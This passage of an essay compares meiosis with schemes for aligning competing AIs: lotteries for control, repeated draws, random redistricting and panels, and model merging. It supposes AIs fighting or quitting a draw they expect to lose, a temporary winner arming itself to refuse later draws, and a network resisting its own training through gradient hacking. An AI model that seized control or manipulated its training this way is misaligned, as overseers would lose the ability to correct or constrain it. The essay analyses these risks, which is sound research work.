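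Consent affects whether the parties to a fair draw stay in it, though not whether the draw aligns their interests once it is in place. Genes can escape meiosis in rare cases. Elmore's example is a cypress, *Cupressus dupreziana*, whose offspring inherit only the pollen parent's genes, and Elmore thinks the species is close to extinction as a result. The pollen parent's genes do twice as well in each seedling as they would under ordinary inheritance, so the risk of extinction doesn't prevent this. Unlike genes, AIs that could foresee such a result might hold back, but they could also foresee that they were about to lose the draw, which would give them a reason to leave.

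### Small lots and short terms

AIs could move closer to meiosis by tossing a coin for each decision or project instead of for the whole future. For AIs with diminishing returns, a single draw is worse than an even split, but even five draws would recover most of the difference.

This works only if winning one decision is useful without winning the others. If a goal succeeds only when ten decisions all go its way, each AI has one chance in 1,024 of success. Separate draws for each chromosome work for genes because the two alleles at a locus usually do versions of the same job, so nearly any combination makes a working body. But half of a plan to make paperclips combined with half of a plan to make staples may produce nothing useful.

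The AIs could also draw for temporary control and repeat the draw later. Suppose that two equally strong AIs draw every year for control of a territory whose present and future use is worth 1 in total, and that a fraction β of this value lies beyond the current year. The loser gets nothing this year and expects β/2 from later draws. If a war would destroy a fraction d of the value, fighting would give it (1 − d)/2. It therefore accepts the result if

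β ≥ 1 − d

With d at 0.3, at least 70% of the value has to lie in later years. Patient AIs would easily meet that condition, so the draw could bind a loser that wasn't helpless. When a single lottery decides permanent control, β is 0.

The winner is then the greater danger, because it can use its year in control to arm. At the next draw it expects 0.5 from taking part and 0.7 times its chance of victory from fighting, so it will refuse to take part once that chance is above about 71%. An ordinary allele, by contrast, gets no better odds in the next draw after winning one. The AIs would have to limit what a temporary winner could do, as constitutions try to limit governments.

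Millidge suggests that AIs might merge for a while and then separate, as slime mould cells do when they gather to reproduce and then disperse. A temporary merger would be closer to the biological model than a permanent one, since an organism is itself a temporary coalition of genes. But it wouldn't help the paperclip and staple AIs, because they disagree about an outcome that they can't take turns having.

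### Random redistricting

The most developed proposal for copying meiosis comes from politics and concerns gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts to favour a party or politician. Ågren and colleagues give the example of a state with 50 precincts and five seats, in which 60% of voters support the purple party and 40% support the green. One map gives purple three seats and green two. Another gives purple all five, and a third gives green three.

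They propose that an algorithm should randomly redraw the districts before every election. In Texas, for instance, it would scatter 36 points across the state according to population density and draw districts of equal population around them. A more radical version would build each district from scattered areas and randomly assign politicians to districts. Representatives who didn't know which voters they would face next would have to appeal to a wider public, much as a gene whose future companions are unpredictable does best by helping the whole organism.

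This proposal copies crossing over and lets voters decide who wins the seat. A goal lottery instead copies segregation and awards the prize itself by chance. Redistricting also repeats the draw at every election and lets the losers run again, so it is closer to meiosis than a goal lottery is in those respects.

Ågren and colleagues acknowledge that stable districts let representatives build local knowledge and form lasting relationships with organisers, and that constant changes could confuse voters and reduce turnout. They have not modelled how their scheme would compare with other methods. Too much shuffling would probably shut out minorities. If the algorithm assigned voters to districts entirely at random in a state that is 60% purple, the purple share of a district of 800,000 people would almost never differ from 60% by more than a fraction of a percentage point. Purple would win every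 seat, which Ågren and colleagues call arguably a distortion. Districts made from scattered areas would vary more, but they would tend towards the same result as the areas became smaller and more numerous.

Committees of AIs would face the same trade-off, because larger panels give a minority less chance of seizing a decision but also less chance of ever getting its way. Suppose that a panel drawn at random from 1,000 AIs makes each decision, and that 30% of the AIs belong to one faction. With a panel of one, the faction decides 30% of the questions, and the scheme is a separate goal lottery for each question. The faction has a majority about 16% of the time with panels of five, and less than 2% of the time with panels of 25.

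Reshuffling would make it harder to trade votes. Two particular AIs would serve together on a panel of five only about once in 50,000 decisions, so neither could count on the other to return a favour. Crossing over similarly breaks up cabals of genes. But reshuffling would also remove the repeated dealings that, according to Millidge, make honest cooperation worthwhile.

Randomness may not be necessary if a disinterested party can run the process. Ågren and colleagues report that Canada had independent bodies draw its districts from the 1960s, which practically ended gerrymandering there. Two AIs that could find a referee they both trusted would have less need to copy meiosis, though they might still want the referee to toss a coin.

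### Drive inside a neural network

Elmore compares meiotic drive with gradient hacking, which might happen during the training of a single AI. Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors. Gradient hacking is the mostly hypothetical case in which a network, or part of one, influences these adjustments to protect itself.

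Elmore likens a network that has its own goals and works out how to manipulate its training to cancer, and circuits that merely resist change to meiotic drive. Such circuits might persist, for example, because disturbing them would increase the network's errors, whether or not they served the purpose of the training. Elmore labels these ideas speculation, and they concern conflict within one network, not a bargain between two.

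The essay calls recombination "the major genetic alignment technology" because it prevents genes from forming lasting alliances against the organism. When a reader asked for a parallel in AI, Elmore replied that there probably isn't one. Recombination needs matching chromosomes with the same genes in the same places, and a network's parameters have no such counterparts. The closest thing would be a mechanism that reassorted circuits to keep them from forming alliances. Another reader proposed dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. That might interfere with a self-protecting circuit, but it might also favour circuits with backup copies.

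Networks that started from the same base model do have counterparts, since each parameter in one corresponds to a parameter in the other. Developers already combine such networks. *Exploring Model Kinship for Merging Large Language Models* (2024) compares repeated merging with the selective breeding of animals, in which breeders choose parents with desirable traits. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) merged an agent trained for coding with one trained to use memory. Its method had the best average score of the merging methods tested, and the merged agent did better than the original coding agent on one coding benchmark.

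These mergers resemble recombination in that one network combines contributions from two parents. But the developer's method determines what is kept, and neither parent's contributions get a fair chance. The mergers also combined skills that hardly compete, since coding and memory involved largely separate parameters. Merging incompatible goals this way would be much riskier, because a mixture of the two networks might pursue neither goal. A draw that picks one whole network avoids that risk but leaves the other side with nothing.
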